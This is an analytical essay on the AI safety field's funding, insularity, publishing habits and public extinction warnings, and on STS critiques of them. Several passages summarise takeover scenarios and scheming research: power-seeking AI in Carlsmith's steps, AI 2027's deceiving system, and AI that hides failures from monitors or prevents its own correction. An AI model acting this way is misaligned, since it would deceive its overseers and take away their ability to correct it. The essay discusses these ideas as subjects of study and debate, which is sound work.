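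AI safety had the least evidence and came to receive far more money. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, declined to recommend a grant to MIRI. He explained that he knew little about AI and so looked to people who ought to know better, few of whom endorsed MIRI's mission or its ability to carry it out. By 2015 Open Philanthropy had changed its position. Karnofsky now believed that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about the issues than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. From 2016 to 2023, the foundation gave more than $270 million to AI research with a safety focus, including $30 million to OpenAI, then a non-profit, and $14 million to MIRI.

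Taillandier and colleagues conclude that claims to technical expertise help to create philanthropic value. A grant counts as valuable because somebody has estimated how much good it might do, and people accept the estimate because they accept that person's competence. Deep uncertainty need not lower the estimate. Open Philanthropy looked for "hits", long shots of which a few might do enormous good, and on that approach a small chance of preventing extinction can outweigh a reliable supply of bed nets.

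This is a convincing account of how funders make decisions, but whether Karnofsky decided wrongly is a separate question. He was right that few academics had studied the dangers of advanced AI. The investigation that changed his mind was weak, because it consisted largely of informal conversations with researchers and investors who had already warned publicly about those dangers.

The test he applied in 2011 would also give a different result now. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics considered the subject "very fringe". Many established AI researchers have since publicly endorsed the concern, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who were well known long before Open Philanthropy began funding such work. Endorsements from younger researchers count for less, because the foundation's money helped train many of them.

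Incentives could also discourage work on AI safety. A computer science professor told the interviewers that he avoided the field because he would stop getting grants and could not support his students, which shows that scepticism could be a career decision too. A graduate student had first thought that the arguments for AI safety conflicted with what he knew about machine learning, but changed his mind after thinking about the moral weight of future people. His account fits the critics' picture of a field held together by moral conviction.

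Taillandier and colleagues treat the movement's turn from poverty to AI as the outcome of a continuing argument inside it, not as the betrayal of its commitment to evidence that critics had described. Their interviewees voiced many doubts. One compared the expected values in longtermist reasoning to "magic numbers", and another hoped that longtermism was not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult". Voicing such doubts to an academic interviewer is safer than voicing them to a funder, but the philosopher Peter Singer, whose work inspired the movement, had expressed reservations in print in 2015.

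### How separate are safety and ethics?

Roytburg and Miller make the comparison that the Princeton study left out. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and security. They searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms and used a language model to remove irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

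The study found that 83.1 per cent of collaborations joined authors from the same camp. The figure was 73.5 per cent for safety researchers and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers, so both groups mostly wrote with their own members, and the difference between them was small. Any criticism of AI safety based on these figures would apply nearly as much to AI ethics.

The headline number also overstates the separation. About half of the 4,564 authors had written papers whose terms came from both lists. Roytburg and Miller stress that a small elite connects the two fields, because 58 per cent of the shortest co-author chains between them pass through the best-connected 1 per cent of authors. But the figure was still 53 per cent when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of that concentration comes from a few people who write with a great many others, as happens in any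 science. Only 16.9 per cent of pairs with one safety and one ethics author were within five co-authorship steps of each other, against 21.5 per cent with shuffled labels, which is better evidence of separation.

The study covers only conference papers, not forum posts or preprints, which researchers put online before or instead of peer review. The most insular safety researchers may be the ones who never submit to a conference, so the study could understate the gap. It could also overstate the gap, because people can read each other's work without writing a paper together, and a map of co-authors doesn't show that.

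A study that gives the opposite impression has the same gap in coverage. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers and found that AI safety covers far more than existential risk. The largest group of papers dealt with noisy or unusual data, which can make a classifier fail, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, which includes whether a system would let people correct it and what happens when it can change its own code. They see continuity with older work on safe aircraft and medicines, and worry that people who doubt existential risk will resist safety measures if they equate AI safety with existential risk.

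The reviewers' search method helped to produce this result. They searched for papers about AI whose titles, abstracts or keywords included forms of "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" matches many ordinary statistics papers by people who may never have thought of themselves as AI safety researchers. The search also excluded the forums and ended in November 2023. Critics who describe a small community preoccupied with extinction and reviewers who describe a broad engineering field may both be right, because they describe different people.

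In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider a simple definition of AI safety as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. This would include research on biased hiring software and much of AI ethics. They find the definition appealing but in tension with how the field's own researchers and organisations talk. If people use this broad definition to claim expertise but a narrower one to set priorities, they gain authority from work that their priorities leave out. Critics could fairly question the legitimacy of doing this, though none of these studies measured how often it happens.

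### Missing people and missing checks

Two studies from 2026 look at the field's methods. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about research with human subjects, such as experiments, interviews and fieldwork. Respondents across disciplines agreed that such research was valuable, though technical researchers tended to value it less and worked with other disciplines less often. The main obstacles were lack of time, money and access to participants. Many respondents also reported tensions with their mentors and institutions.

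Research on explainable AI shows why leaving out human subjects can be an analytic gap. Researchers built tools that give reasons for an AI system's decisions, assuming the reasons would help people use the systems well. Later experiments found that explanations could make users rely on a system too much and make worse decisions. Anyone studying whether chatbots manipulate people or make them dependent could make the same mistake by testing only the chatbot. This matters less for questions such as whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test, which researchers can study without human subjects.

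Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference on safe and ethical AI, and they note that people who agreed to an interview were probably already interested in human research. Seven in ten of those surveyed worked in academia. The agreement about the value of human research may therefore be weaker among safety researchers in companies.

The other study concerns independent checking. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that alignment research needs stricter standards than ordinary AI research. Most AI papers only have to show that a system can do something well on average, while safety researchers have to support claims that a system will not do something even when someone tries to make it. One rare failure may then matter more than a thousand successes. Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for documenting and checking such claims,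 with four levels of disclosure so that researchers need not publish dangerous details or trade secrets. He doesn't claim that following the code would prove any system safe.

Navaie's evidence so far comes from ten alignment papers, which he coded alone as a pilot for a larger study. Nine included substantive statements of their uncertainties or limitations, which doesn't suggest a dogmatic field. None cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attempt to break its central claim, though Navaie calculates that up to 28 per cent of papers in the field could do so. The measure also disadvantages new work, since a paper can't cite a replication done after it appeared. A fairer count would include checks made in the two years after publication, and would cover ordinary machine learning papers for comparison.

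### The defence of speed

Members of the community avoid journals partly because publishing is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. A warning about a model may be published after the company has replaced the model. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years might feel there is no time to write papers.

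They also doubt that peer review would add much. Reviewing in computer science is unpaid and compulsory, and some overworked reviewers pass the job to ChatGPT, which a leading conference has condemned. Adam Gleave of the research group FAR.AI said that people have usually seen the important papers on social media before the conference. Most machine learning researchers post preprints for the same reason. LessWrong and the Alignment Forum can also produce detailed criticism within days, which few journals manage.

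Recruiting people you know also saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was recruiting for a small team, said that he needs to vet strangers but not people he already knows. This is reasonable for a team of five, but if everyone in a field recruits that way, an outsider with a better idea may never get a chance to present it.

The argument from short timelines is partly circular, since researchers who skip outside scrutiny because they expect powerful AI soon are relying on a forecast that also needs scrutiny. But there is evidence of rapid AI progress beyond the community's own claims, since forecasters of every kind underestimated it in the 2022 tournament. The need for speed is a good reason to publish before review but not to skip review altogether, because researchers can post a result and then submit it to a conference, as much of machine learning does.

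Other reasons are less flattering. In 2023, Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy and nobody wanted to. None of these reasons concerns quality. The first describes insularity, and a small community can't know what it would learn from people it doesn't talk to.

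Transformer reports that academic researchers in language processing complain about newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. They say the newcomers "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods because they don't engage with the established literature. This wastes time the newcomers were trying to save.

### How to test for insularity

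Shared funders, venues and vocabulary show that insularity could be distorting the community's conclusions, but not whether it is or in which direction. The funding networks that critics describe would favour finding danger. Companies have the opposite incentive, and a former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. A safety researcher may face both pressures.

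Researchers could test this by drawing random samples of experimental results from the forums and from peer-reviewed conferences, and paying teams with no ties to either to replicate them. If the forum results failed more often, the community would be giving up reliability for speed. If they held up equally well, the complaint about missing peer review would be much weaker. The comparison should use results of similar age and importance, because people tend to submit their most polished work to conferences.

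Transformer quotes a team of researchers who fear that studies of "scheming", in which an AI system appears to pursue hidden goals, may repeat the errors of the scientists who taught apes to sign about fifty years ago. Those scientists wanted to find language and saw it in ambiguous gestures. Herbert Terrace, who had led one of the projects, reviewed the videotapes and reported in 1979 that his chimpanzee had mostly been copying its teachers. Safety researchers could check their own interpretations by mixing transcripts of apparent scheming with ordinary ones and giving them to readers who don't know which are which or what the study hopes to find. If these readers couldn't pick out the scheming, the original interpretation probably came from the researchers' expectations.

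A third study could use the prize competitions. A funder would publish its estimates, have judges from several fields choose the strongest opposing arguments, and then publish revised estimates with reasons. Several such rounds would show whether the community ever changes its estimates in response to outsiders' arguments, and whether it accepts arguments for lower risk as readily as arguments for higher risk. A funder that never changed its estimates might still be right, but outsiders would have less reason to think it had weighed the evidence.

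These tests work best for experiments and for arguments that people can state in full, and would do little to check a long-range forecast of extinction. They would not be expensive. According to Transformer, Coefficient Giving alone has put more than 205 million dollars into work on advanced AI since January 2024, and 1 per cent of that would pay outside teams to rerun many experiments.

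## The 2023 extinction warnings read as visions of the future

The AI safety community argues mostly in forums and preprints that few outsiders read. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, put the community's main worry into one sentence for the general public, which said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. That September the president of the European Commission quoted it to the European Parliament. Researchers who draw on STS have since treated warnings of this kind as visions of the future, and have asked what they leave out and which policies they favour.

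### A sentence that many people could sign

According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis. Philosophers, economists, physicists and pandemic scientists also signed. In *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, Roose (2023) counted more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers working in AI. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, was among them, but CIO Dive found nobody from Amazon or Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models.

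The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes their preamble, which said that people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks and that a succinct statement might "open up discussion". Brevity also widened the range of people who could sign. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had not signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause two months earlier, which warned of "nonhuman minds" that might replace us. The May statement did not ask anyone to stop anything, and it left out how or when AI might kill everyone and who should do the mitigating, so people who wanted to halt AI development and people who planned to continue more carefully could both agree with it.

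That day the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) raised the question of whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Investors may well conclude that a product capable of ending the world is worth a lot of money. This could help explain why executives were comfortable signing a sentence that committed them to nothing. It doesn't explain why the many professors with nothing to sell signed it, or why Hinton did, since he had just left Google to speak freely about the dangers.

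A sociotechnical imaginary needs a group that shares a vision, public performances of it and institutions that back it. The statement had the first two from the start, but it described only a future to avoid. The signatories would have been unlikely to agree on a future to aim for. The vision also spread beyond the signatories. New Humanist's *He who fights monsters and AI* cites YouGov polls in which the share of Britons who ranked AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7 per cent in 2022 to 17 per cent in 2023. ChatGPT was released between those polls, so the rise can't be attributed to the statement alone.

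The warning gained institutional backing on 13 September 2023, when Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated it in her annual address. ANSA (2023) reported that she proposed a global panel of scientists, technology firms and independent experts, modelled on the IPCC. Mangin, in *Ursula von der Leyen announces forthcoming initiative*, adds that she urged lawmakers to adopt the EU's AI Act as soon as possible and announced a plan to open Europe's supercomputers to AI companies. She used the fear of extinction to support regulation while also offering the industry more computing power.

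The Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, two years before the statement, largely to deal with harms such as biased decisions about jobs and credit. Von der Leyen used the extinction warning to hurry that law along. Her speech is only one example, but it counts against the common complaint that talk of extinction pushes present harms off the agenda.

### Three manifestos and four questions

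Oldenburg and Papyshev asked how such visions limit what governments consider doing. They compared three manifestos, each representing a wider group: people who fear extinction, "accelerationists", and critics who stress present harms. Below is a rough summary of their four questions and the answers they found.

| | MIRI, *The Problem* (2025) | Marc Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) | DAIR, *Research Philosophy* (2022) |
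|---|---|---|---|
| What does the future look like? | Superintelligent AI disempowers humanity or wipes it out | Technology and markets bring abundance | Technology serves marginalised communities, which can refuse it |
| Who wins and loses? | Whoever controls AI gains briefly, then everyone loses | Entrepreneurs win, and growth eventually benefits all | Elites win unless people redistribute power |
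| What is the role of science and technology? | AI itself takes over scientific discovery | They can solve any material problem | They reflect the interests of those who control them |
| How much choice do people have? | A short time in which governments could agree on a halt | Progress comes if regulators stay out of the way | Inequality deepens unless communities resist |

Oldenburg and Papyshev found that each of the three texts presents the future as depending on the kind of decisive intervention its authors favour. MIRI wants an international "off switch" for AI development, Andreessen wants free markets, and DAIR wants research that affected communities help to lead. Each text therefore makes other policies look pointless or harmful, which narrows the options a government would consider.

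Oldenburg and Papyshev also call all three texts deterministic, which is too strong. MIRI and DAIR both warn of harms that will follow unless people act, and Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves describe MIRI's "narrow window" for action and DAIR's trust in collective resistance. The claim about narrowing holds up better, because policies that the three texts set against each other could often be combined. For example, a government could let tenants' groups review the software that landlords use to screen tenants, and also agree with other governments to limit the training of the most powerful AI systems.

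One text is a weak basis for describing a whole group. MIRI is among the most pessimistic organisations in AI safety, whereas Altman and Amodei signed the extinction statement and went on building AI. Treating MIRI as typical misses the largest disagreement among people who fear extinction. DAIR's document is mainly about how to run research, for example by paying participants for their labour, so it offers little evidence of how critics picture AI's future. People also write manifestos to promote one course of action, so a study of three manifestos was likely to find three narrow programmes. Oldenburg and Papyshev describe their study as a snapshot and leave a fuller classification to later research.

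Oldenburg and Papyshev also look for the same determinism in government policy. Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, for example, set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which they read as an assumption that more computing power means more danger. But the order also required the commerce secretary to keep the threshold up to date, so its drafters evidently expected to revise it. Oldenburg and Papyshev admit that they don't know whether or how the ideas in these texts reach officials, and suggest interviews to find out. Without that evidence, a similarity between a manifesto and a policy doesn't show that one influenced the other.

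Their alternative is "pragmatic" governance, in which officials would keep public records of AI systems' harms and benefits, test rules in pilot programmes, compensate people who are harmed, and revise the rules as results come in. One objection is that some failures may leave nobody able to revise anything. They reply that officials can treat worst-case scenarios as hypotheses to test, as American nuclear regulators do when they model rare accidents while also tightening the rules after real ones such as Three Mile Island. They concede that the comparison is imperfect, because people have learned from past nuclear accidents, whereas MIRI expects the first AI catastrophe to be final.

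They also praise South Korea's response to Covid-19, which quickly expanded testing and contact tracing and kept adjusting them. South Korea could move fast partly because a 2015 outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus, had exposed its weaknesses. Their approach works when small failures come before large ones and resemble them. A government's choice between pragmatism and MIRI's halt depends heavily on whether AI will fail in this way, which is a factual question.

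### Eighty-one papers on AI out of control

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who draw on STS and the related field of technology assessment, studied a much larger set of texts. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research, for work that mentioned AI together with existential risk, catastrophic risk or human extinction, or that mentioned rogue or uncontrollable AI. The search returned 233 records. They removed 45 duplicates, read the remaining 188 abstracts and kept 110 papers, then dropped 29 that turned out not to fit. At least two of the three researchers read each of the final 81.

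They asked how these papers define AI, connect it to existential risk, and handle time and probability, and which material, institutional and economic conditions the papers discuss.

They found that many authors define AI by measuring it against humans, using the Turing test, games such as chess, or benchmarks. A considerable share say that AI will get out of control once it has consciousness, sentience or autonomy, and they often assume it will acquire them. Many move from discussing AI to artificial general intelligence (AGI) without defining it well.

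The reviewers found calculations of time and probability throughout the papers. Several cite a survey in which experts on average gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2061. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Bareis and colleagues, citing Theodore Porter's work on trust in numbers, think such figures give their authors the authority of experts who can predict the future.

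They found that hardly any of the 81 papers consider background conditions such as the supply of chips, the money behind AI, or international politics. One of the few exceptions is by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argued that AI is unlikely to improve itself explosively because hardware improvement is slowing and research is becoming less productive. AI has since advanced faster than most forecasters expected, but a few years of rapid progress do not establish the much stronger claim Thorstad was disputing, that machines will surpass us as far as we surpass mice.

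The reviewers turned these findings into a checklist for anyone reading a prediction about AI. Its questions include:

- Do the authors rely on games and benchmarks to show progress, or equate human abilities with those of machines?
- Do they move from AI to AGI, and what would they accept as proof that AGI had arrived?
- Do they expect AI's abilities to grow steadily, exponentially or unpredictably?
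- Do they discuss who owns AI, what infrastructure it needs and how governments might regulate it?
- Do they or their employers gain from drawing attention to the subject?

The questions in the review's checklist are good and apply equally well to a company's promise that its AI will cure cancer, but the rest of the review is less convincing.

The review's main weakness is its choice of texts. Bareis and colleagues know that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, but they excluded them because they thought indexing in the two databases ensured rigorous scrutiny. Their search also left out reports by AI companies and most preprints. AI safety researchers publish much of their work in these excluded sources, and the search omitted terms they use, such as "AI alignment" and "loss of control". The finding that almost nobody discusses background conditions is therefore false of the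 field, even if it may be true of the 81 papers. Ajeya Cotra's forecast on the forums, for instance, was mostly about the cost and supply of computing power. The reviewers concede that the databases miss some scientific views, but they mainly mention those of critics, who seem to publish elsewhere.

The reviewers' objection to claims about consciousness also misses the stronger arguments for concern. MIRI argues that a system with no inner life would still be dangerous if it pursued goals well, and notes that AI companies are deliberately building systems that pursue goals because they are profitable. Dung, whom the reviewers include, lists abilities such as planning, persuasion and hacking, all of which people can test by observing what a system does. They can test autonomy the same way, though the reviewers group it with sentience.

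Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have, than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise. That conclusion doesn't follow from the missing background conditions. Any estimate of how dangerous AI is should take chips and politics into account, but including them could raise the estimate as easily as lower it. A chip shortage or a financial crash would slow AI down. Rivalry between the United States and China could speed it up, and might tempt both governments to skip safety tests.

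Some of the review's remarks about politics are also wrong. It dates Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill, to August 2024, but the legislature passed the bill that month and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The phrase it quotes to show the bill's "alarmist" framing comes from a legislative committee's analysis. It also credits a computer victory at the board game Go to Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, instead of DeepMind's AlphaGo. These errors are small, but they passed peer review, which the researchers had relied on to select good papers.

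Bareis and colleagues make a larger mistake about the people around Donald Trump. They write that the ties of the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen to Vice President JD Vance have helped to move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking. The claim has some basis for Elon Musk, whom they also name, because he has warned about AI since 2014 and signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Andreessen, however, is the accelerationist in Oldenburg and Papyshev's comparison, and in his manifesto he treats talk of existential risk as an obstacle to progress. Trump's executive order of January 2025 aimed to remove barriers to American leadership in AI. A few weeks later, Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". When Bareis and colleagues submitted their review in August 2025, most of the people they name opposed a focus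 on existential risk.

### How explicit is the threat?

Sheila Jasanoff commented on the warnings in an April 2024 episode of the Harvard Gazette podcast *Harvard Thinking*. After decades of studying risk, she was struck by "how inexplicit this idea of threat is". People linked AI to extinction, she said, but said very little about how one would lead to the other. She wondered whether they imagined AI taking control of nuclear arsenals, or gradually displacing the human capacity to think. The promises of AI seemed to her much more specific than the threats, and this troubled her.

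She was right about the May 2023 statement and much of the news coverage. But several safety researchers had already described in detail how a disaster could happen, and others have done so since.

Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, published two such accounts on the forums in 2019. In one, people use AI to pursue whatever they can measure, such as reported crime or company profits, until institutions gradually stop serving what anyone wants and nobody can correct them. In the other, AI systems that seek influence spread through the economy and then stop cooperating during some crisis. The first, slower account is close to Jasanoff's second guess.

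In 2021, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, split the argument into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070, people can afford to build capable AI systems that plan and act on their own | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% |
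| Some unsafe systems seek power and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplied together, these probabilities give about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent. The numbers are as subjective as Toby Ord's, but a critic can see which step she rejects. For example, someone who thinks governments would intervene after the first trillion dollars of damage can lower the fifth figure from 40 per cent to 4, which reduces the product to about 0.5 per cent.

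The most detailed scenario is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, an American company automates its own research, and Chinese agents steal one of its models. When the company's staff find signs that a later system is deceiving them, the race with China makes it hard to slow down. In one ending, the AI systems kill almost everyone with biological weapons, and in the other, people slow down and keep control. The scenario covers chips, data centres, espionage and job losses, many of the conditions that Bareis and colleagues found missing.

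*AI 2027* is useful for showing which events the danger depends on. It would be a mistake to read it as a prediction that these particular things will happen, because each added event makes the whole story less likely, although it may make the story feel more convincing.

Some writers, such as MIRI founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, defend leaving out the details. He has argued that we can be sure a strong chess program will beat a novice without being able to predict its moves. The comparison supports his argument less than he wants, because we trust the chess program for its long record of wins, and there is no such record of machines against humanity. The program also starts with the same pieces as its opponent, whereas an AI system would have only the access that people had given it or that it could obtain. A scenario has to specify how much access the system could obtain.

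Jasanoff's complaint therefore identifies a real gap in the public warnings, but not in the research behind them. A fairer criticism of the research is that the published scenarios disagree. In Christiano's scenario institutions drift for years, while in *AI 2027* the deaths come suddenly, and a policy that prevents one outcome may not prevent the other. A politician who quotes a one-sentence warning doesn't learn from it which outcome to prepare for.

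Jack Stilgoe, an STS scholar at University College London, made a different complaint in "Technological risks are not the end of the world", a 2024 article in *Science*. He worried that the focus on existential risk would draw attention away from AI's more ordinary problems. Bareis and colleagues similarly argue that attention is limited, so attention given to one possible future is lost to other problems. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a version of this in 2025, in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophes, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. A survey can't show how officials or journalists divide their time, so the complaint may still apply to them.

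### The future that the critics assume

The rule of symmetry requires asking the critics the same questions. In the podcast, Jasanoff said she expected AI to bring both good and bad surprises. She thought the United States, in particular, prefers speeding technology up to slowing it down, and she observed that industrial societies invested in managing waste much later than in production, and only after "some really big disasters". The gains might also be uneven. Machine looms displaced poorer workers, and now only the very rich can afford hand-woven silk. She did not assume that things would go well, and asked whether the whole world could be "sleepwalking". But in the future she described, AI resembles earlier technologies in that its harms fall unevenly and institutions respond, though late.

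Bareis and colleagues picture a future in which a few large companies own the infrastructure and AI remains their instrument. They single out one of the 81 papers, by Dominic Leggett, which compares superintelligence to the corporate economy. Leggett writes that we have already built a "corporate market machine" that is "infinitely better" than any human at manipulating and controlling individuals. Bareis and colleagues praise this as a novel perspective. It should have worried them by their own checklist, because it is a dramatic comparison between humans and machines and the passage they quote gives no measurement to support it.

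Neff (2025), in *Can Democracy Survive AI?*, draws on STS to argue that AI has "inherent tendencies toward centralization and control". In a shorter article, *Whether democracy can survive AI will depend on us*, she warns that letting technology magnates choose which systems to build would harm democracy and put private gain before public benefit. Her warning has the same form as MIRI's, with a different disaster and remedy. Her forecast is better supported in one respect, because a handful of companies already own most of the computing power, while nobody has yet lost control of a superintelligent machine.

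These critics assume, but seldom state, that people will still be able to correct AI after it has done serious harm. This is reasonable, since it has held for every earlier technology. But an AI system, unlike a loom or a nuclear reactor, might be able to plan and act to prevent its own correction. A critic who thinks this impossible or very unlikely should say why, just as Carlsmith says why he thinks it possible. Both sides could also say in advance what would change their minds. If AI systems become much more capable and their failures stay visible and reversible, the critics' view becomes more likely. Systems that hide their failures from the people monitoring them, or that developers can't shut down, would support the safety researchers' view.

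The 2023 warnings can be criticized for leaving out the public, even if they were right about the danger. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore discusses a later statement, "We Must Act Now", which more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed, including 17 Nobel laureates. She objects that technology leaders keep saying what "we" must decide without including the public in that "we". The 2023 statement similarly declared a "global priority" on the authority of its signatories, although billions of other people also have a stake in how much freedom or prosperity to give up to reduce the danger.

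## Cambridge and Oxford: why few STS scholars joined the field

Bareis and colleagues studied the debate over AI risk using two databases, and Jasanoff commented on it from Harvard. At Oxford and Cambridge, STS scholars worked in the same universities as existential-risk researchers for years and could have met them in person, but hardly any joined the new field.

### Who the institutes hired

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) began with three salaried researchers besides its director, Nick Bostrom. Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, writes that it drew on philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics. Anders Sandberg was an early recruit, and Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* describes how he got the job. The philosophy faculty interviewed him, and he explained some neuroscience and mentioned that he could design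 websites. He then lodged with Bostrom in the home of the moral philosopher Derek Parfit. An STS scholar applying to FHI would also have had to impress the philosophy faculty.

Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) drew on a wider range of subjects. Kim Hecker, a doctoral student in politics, regularly attended talks, workshops and conferences at both institutes between 2014 and 2018. Hecker's *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being* (2018) lists law, economics, astrophysics, statistics and synthetic biology among the field's disciplines. Hecker found that history and political theory played no prominent part. STS is not on the list, though Hecker doesn't claim it is complete.

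Nobody seems to have counted the STS scholars at either institute, so the evidence that they were missing comes mostly from insiders' recollections and one student's observations. Bibliographies of the field don't settle whether they were missing. CSER's *The Existential Risk Research Assessment (TERRA)* uses crowdsourcing and machine learning to find relevant publications every month, but it selects them by subject, not by the author's discipline. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2024), in *The State of Global Catastrophic Risk Research*, searched a database for "existential risk" and "global catastrophic risk", found 3,437 documents, and grouped those that cited the same works into ten clusters, including AI, climate change, pandemics and transhumanism. None is about STS, but an STS scholar could have written papers in any of them.

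Their search also missed people who study catastrophes without using either phrase. Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, although scholars have worked on it since 1945. A comparison Bostrom made in 2013 had a similar problem. He complained that the Scopus database listed 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. The literary scholars Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods repeated his search in 2020 for *Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of their book *Calamity Theory*, and found 2,103 papers on dung beetles and 100 on human extinction. But they also found 7,166 papers on genocide, by scholars who study mass death without calling it extinction.

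### What STS scholars studied instead

James Martin, the computing consultant whose gift launched FHI, also funded the Institute for Science and Civilization at Oxford's business school. The institute's director, the anthropologist Steve Rayner, worked on climate policy and later on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Steve Woolgar, who helped invent the close study of laboratory life in the 1970s, was a professor of marketing at the same school. At Cambridge, the historian Simon Schaffer had shown how seventeenth-century experimenters won one another's trust, and the sociologist Sarah Franklin studied IVF and cloning.

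Elsewhere, STS scholars and sociologists close to them studied dangers that appear on existential-risk lists, such as nuclear power (Jasanoff and Kim) and genetically modified crops (Wynne). In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the sociologist Lynn Eden asked why American war planners spent decades calculating the blast damage from nuclear weapons but left out fire, which could destroy a much larger area. She traced the omission to the Second World War, when the air force built its expertise around blast, and to a lasting belief among planners that fire was too unpredictable to model. Her book does not use the term "existential risk", but it explains how competent people can underestimate a catastrophe for half a century.

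### The exceptions

A few people did work in both fields. The historian of climate science Paul Edwards, who ran Stanford's STS programme, helped start the university's existential-risk initiative and co-taught a course on preventing human extinction. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, published his article on technological determinism in *Science, Technology, & Human Values*, a leading STS journal, before he led FHI's work on AI governance.

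Lalitha Sundaram, a CSER researcher who works on biotechnology, applied STS ideas to the field's own concerns. In *Existential Risk and Science Governance* (2023), she objected that existential-risk researchers tend to see only two options for governing science, strict control from above or leaving scientists alone. She wanted them to think of governance as everything that steers a technology, including training, professional bodies, funding and laboratory habits.

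One of her examples is the 1975 conference at Asilomar in California, where molecular biologists agreed on safety rules for combining DNA from different organisms. Scientists often cite it as a model of self-regulation. They had voluntarily put off some experiments beforehand, and as far as anyone knows, everyone complied. But about 150 molecular biologists attended alongside a handful of lawyers and one bioethicist, and the agenda covered how to do the experiments safely but left out possible uses of the results, including biological warfare and gene therapy.

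Sundaram also interviewed members of the "DIY-bio" community, who do biology outside universities and companies. Some existential-risk researchers worry that a lone amateur might engineer a dangerous pathogen. She found that many community laboratories screened applicants, required members to sign a code of ethics, and made people work in pairs or groups. This helps correct the picture of the typical hobbyist but does less to address the worry, because someone planning an attack could avoid such laboratories and would be unlikely to volunteer for an interview. Her interviews support the narrower conclusion that community laboratories are well placed to notice a member who behaves oddly, and that treating them all as suspects would waste this advantage.

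Adrian Currie, a philosopher of science who worked at CSER, argues in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* that scientists' incentives are poorly suited to studying existential risk. He distinguishes "cold" searches, in which researchers methodically try answers close to what they already believe, from "hot" searches, in which they jump to distant ones. He argues that science currently rewards cold searches, but existential risks are so unprecedented and complex that hot ones are needed.

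He illustrates the difference with dinosaurs. For more than a century, palaeontologists assigned newly found fossils to one of two groups, the bird-hipped or the lizard-hipped. In 2017 a new analysis divided the family tree differently. Critics failed to re-establish the old version, so researchers could consider possibilities they would previously have ruled out.

Currie concedes that he offers few concrete reforms. A wider search also helps only if researchers can recognise a good answer when they find one, as in Hong and Page's model. But Currie points out that cautious researchers can together explore a wide range of ideas if they start from very different beliefs. If he is right, existential-risk institutes could have widened their search by hiring a few ordinary STS scholars.

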